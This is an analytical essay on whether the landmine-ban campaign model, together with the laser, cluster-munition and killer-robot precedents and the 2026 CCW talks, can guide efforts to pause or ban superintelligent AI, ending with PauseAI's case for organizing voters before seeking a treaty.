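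This weak result helped the campaign by showing supporters of a ban that they would not get one in the CCW. More than 40 states already wanted a complete ban. The main alternative forum, the Conference on Disarmament, also required consensus. Pro-ban governments and campaigners had been meeting in Geneva that spring. Williams remembers the early meetings as tentative, with some campaigners worried that governments would take over the effort to weaken it. As the review conference closed on 3 May 1996, Canada invited the pro-ban states to a strategy meeting in Ottawa.

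Fifty governments took part fully in that October meeting, and 24 more observed. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Williams writes that the proposal horrified even the governments that truly wanted a ban. But they had just signed a declaration supporting one, so it was awkward to refuse. Axworthy had turned a general statement of support into a commitment with a deadline, and the heads of the ICRC and the UN backed him at once.

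Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Maslen and Herby describe in detail the series of conferences that followed.

| Date | Place | Participation | What the meeting contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | Vienna | 111 governments | States gave their views on the contents of a treaty, and Austria revised its draft. |
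| April 1997 | Bonn | 121 countries | States debated verification separately from the rest of the text. |
| June 1997 | Brussels | 156 states, of which 97 signed a declaration | Supporters endorsed a comprehensive ban and the December deadline. |
| September 1997 | Oslo | Full participation only for states that supported the Brussels declaration | Negotiators agreed on the final text. |
| December 1997 | Ottawa | 121 signatories | Governments signed the treaty, and three ratified it immediately. |

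The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017), on its own website, gives 122 signatories in December, but Williams agrees with Maslen and Herby on 121.

Disagreement over verification could have delayed the landmine treaty for years. Some governments wanted inspections like those in arms control agreements, while others thought a clear rule mattered more and that detailed checks might discourage states from joining. The ICRC took the second view, arguing that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification. The final text was a compromise that required regular reports and allowed fact-finding missions, which made a quick agreement possible.

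The Oslo conference's voting rules mattered just as much. Delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority when they failed to reach consensus, and only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote. An opponent of a comprehensive ban could attend as an observer but could not block the treaty. The United States took part and proposed exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines inside mixed weapons systems, but the other delegations rejected both. They also rejected another state's request to use mines "under exceptional circumstances" because they thought any such exception would undermine the treaty.

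Williams recalls that the Oslo negotiators produced a treaty stronger than the draft they started with. The mine clearance terms did become stronger, because the negotiators extended the ten-year deadline to all mines in the ground. But they also made concessions, such as giving states four years rather than three to destroy their stockpiles and allowing badly affected countries to ask for more time to clear their land. These concessions let more governments join without weakening the ban on use.

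Some of the campaign's advantages had nothing to do with its tactics. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn attention to mine victims, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Maslen and Herby consider the resulting media coverage significant. They also credit the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, with pushing the talks to an early conclusion. Williams considers the end of the Cold War critical because the two superpowers no longer dominated diplomacy and people could look at how wars had harmed civilians.

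### The ban on blinding lasers

Because pause groups want to prevent a catastrophe, they cannot wait for the kind of evidence that mine clearers had. The closest precedent for a preemptive ban is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons.

Militaries have been interested in lasers since the 1960s. Soldiers use them to measure distances and guide munitions, and a laser can also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors. The same beam can blind the crew, which some defenders of the weapon thought preferable to killing them. When delegates discussed laser weapons in the 1970s, they grouped them with other future weapons, and lasers seemed much less urgent than existing weapons such as napalm.

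After Sweden and Switzerland revived the issue as a separate topic, the ICRC's expert meetings concentrated on what a laser does to the eye. People could imagine going blind even though the weapon was unfamiliar. The injury is sudden and permanent, and no artificial replacement can restore sight. The experts expected many victims to suffer depression and social isolation, and societies would have to pay for their care.

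The ICRC relied on this expertise to persuade governments and did little to mobilize the public or shame opponents. The United States, which had opposed a ban, adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter of the ban. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain helped limit the ban to weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep their other military lasers.

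Maslen and Herby call the laser ban "a basis for hope" that states can restrict weapons before large numbers of people suffer. Human Rights Watch cites it as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons, and PauseAI does the same for superhuman AI. The ban also shows that governments can prohibit a dangerous application without giving up the underlying technology. But doctors already understood blindness and could explain precisely how a laser would cause it, while scientists who warn about superintelligence have to predict the behavior of systems that nobody has built.

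The laser and landmine bans also came about differently. The campaign for the Ottawa landmine treaty used publicity and a majority vote, and the United States stayed out. The ICRC's work on lasers relied on private persuasion in a forum that needed consensus, and the United States joined. AI campaigners who cite both bans cannot assume they would get both the landmine ban's freedom from vetoes and the laser ban's superpower support.

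### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners and sympathetic governments have since used the landmine method twice. In the campaign against cluster munitions, they compared unexploded bomblets to landmines, which most states had already banned. Only 25 states supported a declaration that Sweden presented at the CCW's 2006 review conference, and some feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate outside the CCW. Less than two years later, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

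The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) drew attention back to what nuclear explosions do to people, and worked with states without nuclear weapons to secure the 2017 treaty banning them. The International Human Rights Clinic uses this treaty and the ban on cluster munitions to argue that humanitarian disarmament can succeed in difficult times. States negotiated the cluster munitions ban after the wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the nuclear ban while the nuclear powers were deadlocked elsewhere. This partly answers the worry that the landmine campaign depended on the end of the Cold War. The nuclear treaty is weaker evidence than the cluster munitions ban because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

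### The argument applied to AI

The case for using this model against advanced AI rests on three premises:

1. Campaigners can stigmatize a technology before governments agree to restrict it, and the stigma makes agreement more likely.
2. Willing states can adopt a ban first, without waiting for the most powerful ones.
3. A simple prohibition is easier to campaign for than detailed regulation.

If all three premises hold, pause groups should campaign for a short, absolute ban on developing superintelligence, look for a government willing to lead as Canada did on landmines, and negotiate with whichever states are willing to join. This argument combines the views of several people, most of whom were writing about weapons. Only the premise about willing states has an advocate among them who clearly applies it to superintelligence.

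Kamnerdrat comes closest to stating the premise about stigma in connection with AI, arguing that NGOs helped governments reach a binding agreement by changing how people saw mines, and that AI negotiators should learn from this. But Kamnerdrat is writing about military AI, and finds that the campaign against killer robots has so far had much less influence. The landmine chronology fits the premise reasonably well, because opposition to mines was widespread before Oslo. But governments can express disapproval without committing to a treaty, and at least 36 of those that voted for the UN resolution in December 1996 did not sign the treaty a year later. The laser case suggests that public stigma is not always necessary, since a common fear of blindness and quiet expert work were enough.

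Williams supports the premise about willing states with the example of the Ottawa process, in which small and middle-sized powers refused to weaken the treaty to satisfy a superpower. Maslen and Herby point out that no major treaty on the laws of war had universal support at first. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas. Most states nevertheless observed both agreements.

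Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, applies a similar approach to AI in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. ControlAI also wants national laws before a treaty. Browne thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the first government institute to test AI models. His plan resembles the Ottawa Process, but he does not mention the landmine ban or give any sign that he drew on it.

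The ICRC argued at Oslo that a landmine treaty would do significant good even if only a few states applied it. Any army that stops laying mines leaves fewer in the ground. By contrast, a superintelligence ban would prevent very little in a country where nobody is trying to build it, so its main value at first would be to influence other governments.

Human Rights Watch defends the premise about simple prohibitions in its case against fully autonomous weapons. It argues that under regulation, governments could still acquire the weapons and might be tempted to use them illegally. It says a complete ban would be easier to enforce than partial rules, leave less room for interpretation, and create a stronger stigma. The argument for AI reverses that last step, because it expects stigma to lead to a prohibition. Both could be true if a campaign creates enough disapproval to win a treaty and the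 treaty then adds to that disapproval.

The two landmine agreements support the preference for simple demands, which are easier to campaign for. The 1996 CCW rules distinguished between kinds of mine and ways of using them, while the Mine Ban Treaty banned members from using anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, which a campaigner can explain in one sentence. Even a simple ban needs defined terms, though. Negotiators argued for months about what counted as an anti-personnel mine, and they dropped the word "primarily" to close the gap in the earlier definition.

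A ban on superintelligence fits this premise better than PauseAI's proposed pause, which has separate tests for parameters, computing power and expected capabilities. Browne has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as weapons campaigners tried to put it on governments. However, simplicity helped the landmine campaign partly because states accepted limited verification. MIRI and PauseAI want much more monitoring because a secret training run could defeat the purpose of a ban. The treaties they propose would be harder to explain and negotiate than the one agreed at Oslo.

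### The objection that the banned weapons were marginal

One objection comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by power and self-interest. On one realist view, states ban only the weapons they do not need. If that is right, we can learn little from the landmine treaty about AI, which governments expect to be extremely valuable.

Petrova rejects this view of the landmine and cluster munitions bans, and there is good evidence that militaries did not consider mines marginal. At an ICRC meeting in January 1994, military experts from national governments unanimously described the mine as a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and said their own forces used it responsibly. They blamed irregular forces for most of the civilian casualties. Defense ministries later used similar arguments to resist strict limits at the CCW conference.

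The ICRC found that governments rarely offered evidence for these claims. It could find no systematic military study of whether mines had worked, so it commissioned one, mostly written by Patrick Blagden, a former British combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance. The study examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Minefields were expensive and dangerous to lay and maintain, restricted the movements of the army that laid them, and were of little use without constant observation.

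In February 1996 a group of serving and former military officers unanimously concluded that the humanitarian harm from mines far outweighed their limited military value. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed that conclusion. In 2004 ten officers from eight countries, including the United States and Ukraine, reviewed the study and, according to the ICRC, reaffirmed its conclusion.

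Military opinion did not completely reverse in those two years. The experts at the 1994 meeting were defending national practice, while the later signatories spoke for themselves, and many had retired. The ICRC was also hardly a neutral host, since it had decided to support a ban two years before it convened the 1996 group. Many serving officers probably never changed their minds. On 17 September 1997, the day before the date on the Mine Ban Treaty, President Clinton announced that the United States would stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. The United States still wanted the military benefits of mines. *The Psychological Effects*, a study of how mines affect soldiers, explains that the planned alternatives were supposed to have the same psychological effects as mines without the harm to civilians.

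Supporters of the landmine model can fairly say that military insistence on a weapon's value does not make a ban impossible. Campaigners changed the question from whether mines were useful to whether their usefulness justified the harm, and then showed that armies had exaggerated that usefulness. But if the ICRC study was right, the realists were also partly right, because mines were less valuable than their defenders believed. The case shows that campaigners can correct a mistaken belief in a weapon's importance, but it is much weaker evidence that governments will give up something that actually gives them great advantages.

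Cluster munitions may be a better test, since the International Human Rights Clinic reports that they have been widely used in recent conflicts, including in Ukraine. Even the military value of mines is being debated again. The governments leaving the Mine Ban Treaty cite military necessity, while Tollefsen and Evans, writing for the ICRC in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, argue that modern technology has made mines less relevant.

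A study like Blagden's would not help a campaign against today's AI, which is clearly useful to companies, governments and many ordinary people. Browne argues that superintelligence is different, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would take away every state's sovereignty. If he is right, superintelligence would leave even the country that built it worse off, and governments would have a stronger reason to give it up than they had with mines.

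Governments would have to accept this before anyone built such a system, without a record of 26 conflicts to examine. A government that expected to keep control of superintelligence would expect a decisive advantage from having it first. Browne's argument also applies only to systems that escape control. AI just below that level might be the most valuable, and states that agreed to the ban would still want to build systems as close to the limit as they could.

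## The case that the killer robots campaign shows the model's limits

The campaign against killer robots is the closest thing to a trial of the landmine model on AI. It began in April 2013, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, and veterans of the landmine campaign such as Jody Williams helped lead it. More than thirteen years later, states have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

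Critics of the landmine model disagree about why the killer robots campaign has struggled. Some think its strategy did not suit the weapon. Others think governments want autonomous weapons too much for any campaign to stop them. The difference matters to pause groups because they could avoid a strategic mistake but cannot make AI less useful.

### Three weapons compared

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with the earlier efforts against blinding lasers and landmines. They chose these cases because diplomats often cite them in debates about autonomous weapons, and because both efforts led to bans, one inside the CCW and one outside it.

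They drew up a list of what successful campaigns do from earlier scholarship and sorted it into three groups. Issue components concern how campaigners present the weapon. The message should be simple, concrete and emotional, and should build on rules people already accept. Actor components include winning over gatekeeper organizations, mobilizing the public, lobbying or shaming governments, and forming coalitions. Institution components are choosing a forum, trying to reform its rules, and moving to another forum if it stays blocked.

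Rosert and Sauer found that the two earlier efforts had most of these advantages, while the campaign on autonomous weapons had only some. They gave no scores, so the ratings below summarize their judgments.

| Component | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Strong. Lasers caused one recognizable injury that people already feared. | Strong. Campaigners had casualty data and photographs, and argued that mines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. | Weak. The weapons had no agreed definition, no typical injury and no clear conflict with existing law. |
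| Actors | Strong, although NGOs coordinated less. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch took up the issue, and France and Sweden pushed for a ban. | Strong. More than a thousand NGOs worked with Canada and other governments. | Mixed. The campaign had 160 NGOs in 66 countries, but only 30 states wanted a ban and none led as Canada had. |
| Institution | Unfavorable rules, but the Red Cross had built broad agreement before the conference. | Unfavorable in the CCW, favorable in the Ottawa Process. | Unfavorable in the CCW, with too few supporters to leave it. |

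The first problem with the issue components is that autonomy is a function, which engineers can add to almost any weapon and a crew may switch on for one task and off for the next. From outside, an autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one. Stigmatizing a weapon usually requires a clear line between what is acceptable and what is not, and campaigners had trouble drawing one. They also had no characteristic injury to point to, such as a lost limb or a blinded eye, because an autonomous weapon can injure people in the same ways as any other.

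The name "killer robots" caught the attention of journalists and the public. But it also sounded like science fiction, which let opponents dismiss the talks as speculation about the future. Rosert and Sauer point out that the same futuristic image had held back the first talks on lasers.

Campaigners reused the legal argument that had worked against mines, that the weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Mines will never be able to do this, but autonomous weapons might improve with better sensors and software, and even some opponents accept that armies could use them lawfully in limited circumstances. Autonomous weapons conflict more directly with the idea that humans should keep meaningful control over the use of force. That idea was not yet binding law, so campaigners lacked a firm rule on which to base a prohibition.

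Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign had copied earlier successful campaigns when it should have adapted its strategy to autonomy in weapons. They thought its outreach, expertise and coalition-building were still useful, but saw weaknesses in its argument, the kind of treaty it wanted and its plans for where to negotiate.

This was friendly criticism, since Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who warned about killer robots before the campaign existed. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that their method cannot rank the components or show which combination is enough. Both earlier efforts succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether a campaign with every advantage on the list might still fail.

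### The proposed remedies

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to argue mainly that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity because it treats a person as an object. This objection would still apply however accurate or advanced the weapons became. Rosert and Sauer also expected the public to react more strongly to it than to a claim about the laws of war.

They also proposed demanding that humans keep control of weapons, instead of demanding a ban on one category of them. Negotiators could then write a general duty that applies to any weapon, without having to list which machines count as killer robots.

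Rosert and Sauer's last recommendation was to contest the CCW's consensus rule. Consensus is customary in Geneva, but they argue that the convention does not necessarily require it and that campaigners should lobby for a majority vote. In 2020 they preferred this to leaving the CCW. Thirty states were far short of the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm cascade, and past leaders such as Norway and Canada had stayed relatively quiet.

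The campaign was already moving toward human control when their article appeared. In a November 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it asked for a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Campaigners later emphasised "digital dehumanisation", their term for reducing people to data points, which is close to the dignity argument. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the draft rules that states have since discussed also require "appropriate human judgement and control" but do not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36, an NGO that helped to introduce the idea of meaningful human control, considers that prohibition critical, so campaigners have not given up category bans altogether.

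The years since 2020 have therefore given two of the remedies a partial trial. The consensus rule is unchanged.

### The problem of military value

In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) focus on how much armies want a weapon, which has no separate entry in Rosert and Sauer's list. They credit the landmine campaign's success to its leadership, publicity, use of existing law and access to governments through UN meetings. The killer robots campaign had all of these, yet they expected it to have a harder time.

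One reason was the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons. States could agree to ban landmines and settle the exact definition later. Horowitz and Macdonald thought that autonomous weapons would have to be defined first, because the category might include homing munitions that armies already use. They also doubted that "meaningful human control" would solve the problem, since governments would then argue about what "meaningful" means. Rosert and Sauer's second remedy is open to the same objection.

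Another reason was that autonomous weapons had not yet caused known casualties, so campaigners had no victims to show. This has begun to change. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* cites a UN report on drones used in Libya that were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. By August 2026 the campaign was saying that autonomous weapons were in use on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

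Horowitz and Macdonald thought military value might be the most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. They argued that by the 1990s armies had newer ways to do what mines did. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than a human operator and keep working when radio links fail. A government that gave them up would worry about enemies that kept them.

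Horowitz and Macdonald overstate how ready armies were to give up mines, since military experts told the Red Cross in 1994 that there was no viable alternative. But a weaker version of their contrast holds, because decades of war had shown that mines contributed little, while current wars are making armies more interested in autonomy. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza as a testing ground that helps to normalize automated warfare and build it into military structures. The same use that first gives campaigners victims to point to may also persuade generals that they need the weapon.

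### From the first talks to Resolution 80/57

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. For years the group could only discuss the subject and report back. In June 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that states that wanted a treaty would "move down another path" if the forum produced only talk. Before the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called the meeting the forum's "final chance". A few states, including the United States and Russia, then blocked a negotiating mandate, according to Stop Killer Robots, and the talks continued.

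The talks also became less open. At meetings in 2022 and 2023, Russia asked for NGOs to leave once the formal session had ended, and in 2022 they had to. In February 2023, the United States offered its own alternative, a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that Stop Killer Robots considered among the weakest proposals from any state.

Support grew faster outside the CCW. Seventy states made a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in 2022, and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent treaty negotiations in February 2023. Later that year, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. That December, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

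The CCW gave its experts a somewhat stronger mandate in 2023. They were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They could now draft text without having to decide whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and circulated successive drafts. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany but not Britain, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

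The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed despite the margin, because it wanted the Assembly to launch negotiations and the resolution left the matter with the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states supported the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

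Such votes are weak evidence of what a government will accept in a treaty. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States neither voted against it nor abstained, yet it opposed binding rules in Geneva two years later. The 15 states that abstained included China, India and Israel, as well as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that have since left the Mine Ban Treaty.

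### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Few insiders expected states to meet the 2026 deadline. In March, ThePrint reported that the chair of the expert talks thought states would realistically miss it. The experts finished in September with a report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all their progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

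The decision was up to the CCW Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traced what happened to the wording over the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | States would negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. |
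| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a substitute for "protocol". |
| Friday afternoon | States would negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. |
| Friday night | The protocol becomes an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. |
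| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The reference to prohibitions and restrictions is gone. |

Each change removed a commitment. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" meant the result could be a political declaration instead of a treaty attached to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" meant states no longer had to accept that there should be a treaty. They could work on a text for two years and then decide that it bound nobody. The final wording also dropped the commitment that the text would forbid anything.

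The majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations. Because decisions required consensus, the majority could then only give up more of the text or leave without an agreement.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome, but news agency reports agree on the main points. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules that around 100 countries supported, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). It also quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who found the result disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant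 achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also claimed a significant step forward in a statement that Ziegler reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

They have a point, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But that is a small advance for three years of work, and Russia and the United States can still veto whatever the drafters produce.

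### Past the one-third threshold

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is about 51% of the United Nations' 193 members, and 34 more than Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold requires. Support for the landmine ban began to cascade at about 60 states, but 98 states could not even get the word "negotiate" into a conference report on autonomous weapons.

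The killer robots campaign reached a third of states and then stalled, which shows that campaigners cannot use that threshold to tell when they are about to win. The stall does not strictly refute the theory, which treats reaching a third of states as close to necessary for a cascade but not sufficient.

How far the campaign has passed the threshold depends on how one measures support. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* counted 130 countries that had ever expressed support for a binding instrument, or about 67% of UN members. 85% of members voted for Resolution 80/57. Rosert and Sauer's 30 states in 2020 made up only 16%, but those states wanted a ban, and some of the growth since then must come from the softer demand for regulation.

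None of these figures measures how many states have renounced the weapons. Stop Killer Robots itself noted that the governments that called the draft ready for negotiation in 2025 included some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. The campaign welcomed this as common ground, and these governments' support may well make a treaty more useful. But a norm concerns behavior, and a government can support talks about a rule while still buying the weapons.

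Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states explains the outcome better. *The Political Landscape (2025)* cites an April 2025 tally in which 129 countries favored a binding instrument, 54 were undecided and only 12 were opposed. Those 12 had enough military power to outweigh the rest in a consensus forum. France and Britain were the two critical states that came to support the landmine ban in 1997. France has endorsed negotiations on autonomous weapons, but Britain held back in 2025, and the most important producers remain opposed.

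Another, simpler explanation for the missing cascade is that states have nothing to sign. The landmine cascade consisted of states signing a treaty. As long as one country can stop the CCW from producing a text, even 150 supporters would have no treaty to join.

### Whether the venue failed

Many campaigners blame the forum, the CCW, rather than the landmine model. The landmine campaign also got a weak result from the CCW, in 1996, and succeeded only after the Ottawa Process moved the negotiations elsewhere. In their view, the killer robots campaign has not yet tried this decisive part of the model. Stop Killer Robots has long asked for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

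The 2026 conference strengthened the case for leaving. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to act outside the CCW, and The Express Tribune's report mentions observers and former military officials who want governments to be ready for that. Willing states have three main routes:

- They could use Article 8 of the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots explains it, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference, open to all countries, if a majority of the CCW's 128 parties agree. That means 65 of them.
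- They could ask the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to start negotiations.
- They could organize their own process, as Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions.

Article 8 is the nearest equivalent to Rosert and Sauer's proposal to contest the consensus rule, and support looks promising. By August 2026, 66 parties had called the draft text a basis for negotiations, one more than the article requires. However, endorsing a draft is easier than convening a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. Stop Killer Robots also does not explain what vote the conference would need to adopt a protocol, so states might still be able to veto it.

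Rosert and Sauer's reasons for staying in the CCW have weakened since 2020. Supporters now make up well over a third of all states, and some governments have taken on more of the work. Austria put forward the 2024 Assembly resolution and hosted a conference that 144 states attended, and Brazil spoke for the 42 states in 2025. Neither has yet named a date and invited other states to come and sign, as Canada did in 1996.

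But the venue is only partly to blame. The same forum banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule, because by then no major power wanted to veto the ban. Russia and the United States have reasons to block a ban on killer robots, and those reasons would remain if the talks moved elsewhere.

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution is another reason for doubt. According to Stop Killer Robots (2024), opponents of a treaty managed to weaken it too, and it kept formal work inside the CCW for the time being. The opponents had no veto in the Assembly, so the sponsors could have outvoted them. They evidently chose not to, perhaps because they wanted military powers to join any eventual treaty. If so, they would want the same in a new forum. In 2019, Human Rights Watch warned about states leaving the CCW, and seven years later none had opened a separate treaty negotiation.

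Some researchers think the argument over a treaty has become the obstacle. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh more nuanced considerations than they express in the talks, so the debate can look like a plain choice between a treaty and nothing. SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard makes the same case in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The November conference was a rough test of this diagnosis. Delegates offered a mixture of binding and non-binding elements, but Russia, the government that mattered most that night, still refused to negotiate. Nuance might still help with undecided governments.

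### What the delay means for general AI

The new mandate runs to 2028, fifteen years after the campaign's launch. A pause campaign that began in 2023 and moved at the same speed would reach a similar point in 2038, still without a promise of binding rules. This is only an illustration, since the landmine campaign took about five years to win a treaty. But general AI shares several features that slowed the talks on autonomous weapons. It is software with many uses, governments expect great advantages from it, and negotiators would struggle to define which activity to ban.

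In other respects, a pause is a larger demand. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict what armies may use but let companies keep developing the underlying technology, while a pause would stop some of that development. A pause would affect the companies' customers and investors as well as defense ministries, and most pause groups want far more inspection than the CCW has discussed. Anyone who expects a pause to succeed sooner than a weapons treaty needs to explain why these differences would not slow it down.

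An AI pause might be easier to negotiate than a ban on killer robots. Few companies can train the most capable models, so a deal would need fewer participants than the CCW has members. Limits on computing power are easier to measure than meaningful human control. And a government may fear losing control of its own superintelligence, whereas it expects its autonomous weapons to kill mainly its enemies. These are respectable arguments for a bargain among the leading AI powers, but they give little support to the landmine model's approach of gathering small and middle-sized states first.

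Delay also does more harm when the technology changes quickly. During the talks, armies began using AI to help choose targets, and Stop Killer Robots widened its work to cover targeting and decision-support systems that leave a human formally in charge. Similarly, companies passed PauseAI's proposed GPT-4 limit before any government had taken up the proposal. A treaty that took a decade to negotiate would need a way to revise its limits, or they would mean little by the time it was agreed.

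Pause groups can still learn practical lessons from the Geneva talks. They could avoid forums that need consensus, or agree with friendly governments on a date for leaving one. They could measure progress by national laws and signed commitments, and treat supportive speeches and Assembly votes as a much weaker signal. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both issues, so it is well placed to pass these lessons on. After the conference its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus principle for what he called "an empty agreement". Majority voting would have prevented that result for supporters of a treaty. In negotiations on general AI, though, the outvoted minority could include the United States or China, where companies would be free to keep training the models.

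## The case for organizing voters before seeking a treaty

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have most of the world's governments on their side and still have no treaty, because a few military powers refuse to negotiate one. Some advocates of an AI pause conclude that campaigners should organize voters before gathering a coalition of friendly states, because they think leaders will not sign an agreement that requires sacrifices until it wins them votes. Da Rui and Fournes make this case at length in their 2026 essay for PauseAI.

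Da Rui and Fournes take their main example from PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament (MEP), agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They think many legislators are in the same situation. A good briefing can convince legislators that advanced AI is dangerous, but backing a pause still means opposing an industry their government wants to attract and taking a position before their colleagues do. If no voters write to them about AI, they go back to the issues voters do write about. They lack a constituency, meaning an organized group of citizens whom politicians can identify and expect to vote on the issue.

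### What a pause would require

Da Rui and Fournes argue that an effective pause has to be an international agreement, and that it needs five conditions:

1. The public demands it visibly enough that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Enough experts and senior figures agree that pausing is the responsible course.
3. Several major powers want it strongly enough to make staying out unattractive.
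4. Specialists have a technical and legal framework ready.
5. Campaigners can turn a sudden opening, almost certainly after some dramatic event, into political action.

PauseAI works to build public demand, create political will in major powers and prepare for an opening, and it leaves expert agreement and treaty design mostly to others. In Bill Moyer's terms, PauseAI is a Change Agent that organizes worried Citizens so that Reformers such as ControlAI find politicians with enough voter support to listen. Moyer thought movements tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. On that reading, pause activism has had good briefings and expert warnings but too few organized voters.

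PauseAI is poorly placed to create political will in the major powers. It has no organized presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate body. One potential donor, commenting on the essay, guessed that a treaty started by American policymakers would be about three times as likely to go through as one started by Australian policymakers, but said they had no evidence for the figure. Volunteers from PauseAI Australia replied that smaller countries can influence both the US and China, and that a proposal from a non-aligned state would not look like a surrender by either. That may help once the two countries are looking for a deal, but it does not give their leaders a domestic reason to want one.

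### How numbers are supposed to persuade

Da Rui and Fournes rely on Charles Tilly's claim that political leaders notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians can show worthiness by arguing well. Everyone else shows the other qualities by asking for the same thing in large numbers and giving up time to do it. Even a clumsy letter helps, because a legislator's office counts letters however well they are written. PauseAI's marches serve the same purpose, and the group keeps them mainstream so that cautious politicians can agree with them publicly.

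The same reasoning explains why PauseAI campaigns for a pause even though its goal is to prevent catastrophe by whatever means work. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better policy if one appeared, but think a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of options. They also expect organized voters to help any serious safety measure pass. If they are right, PauseAI could make other measures, such as an international inspection agency, more likely even if it fails to win a pause.

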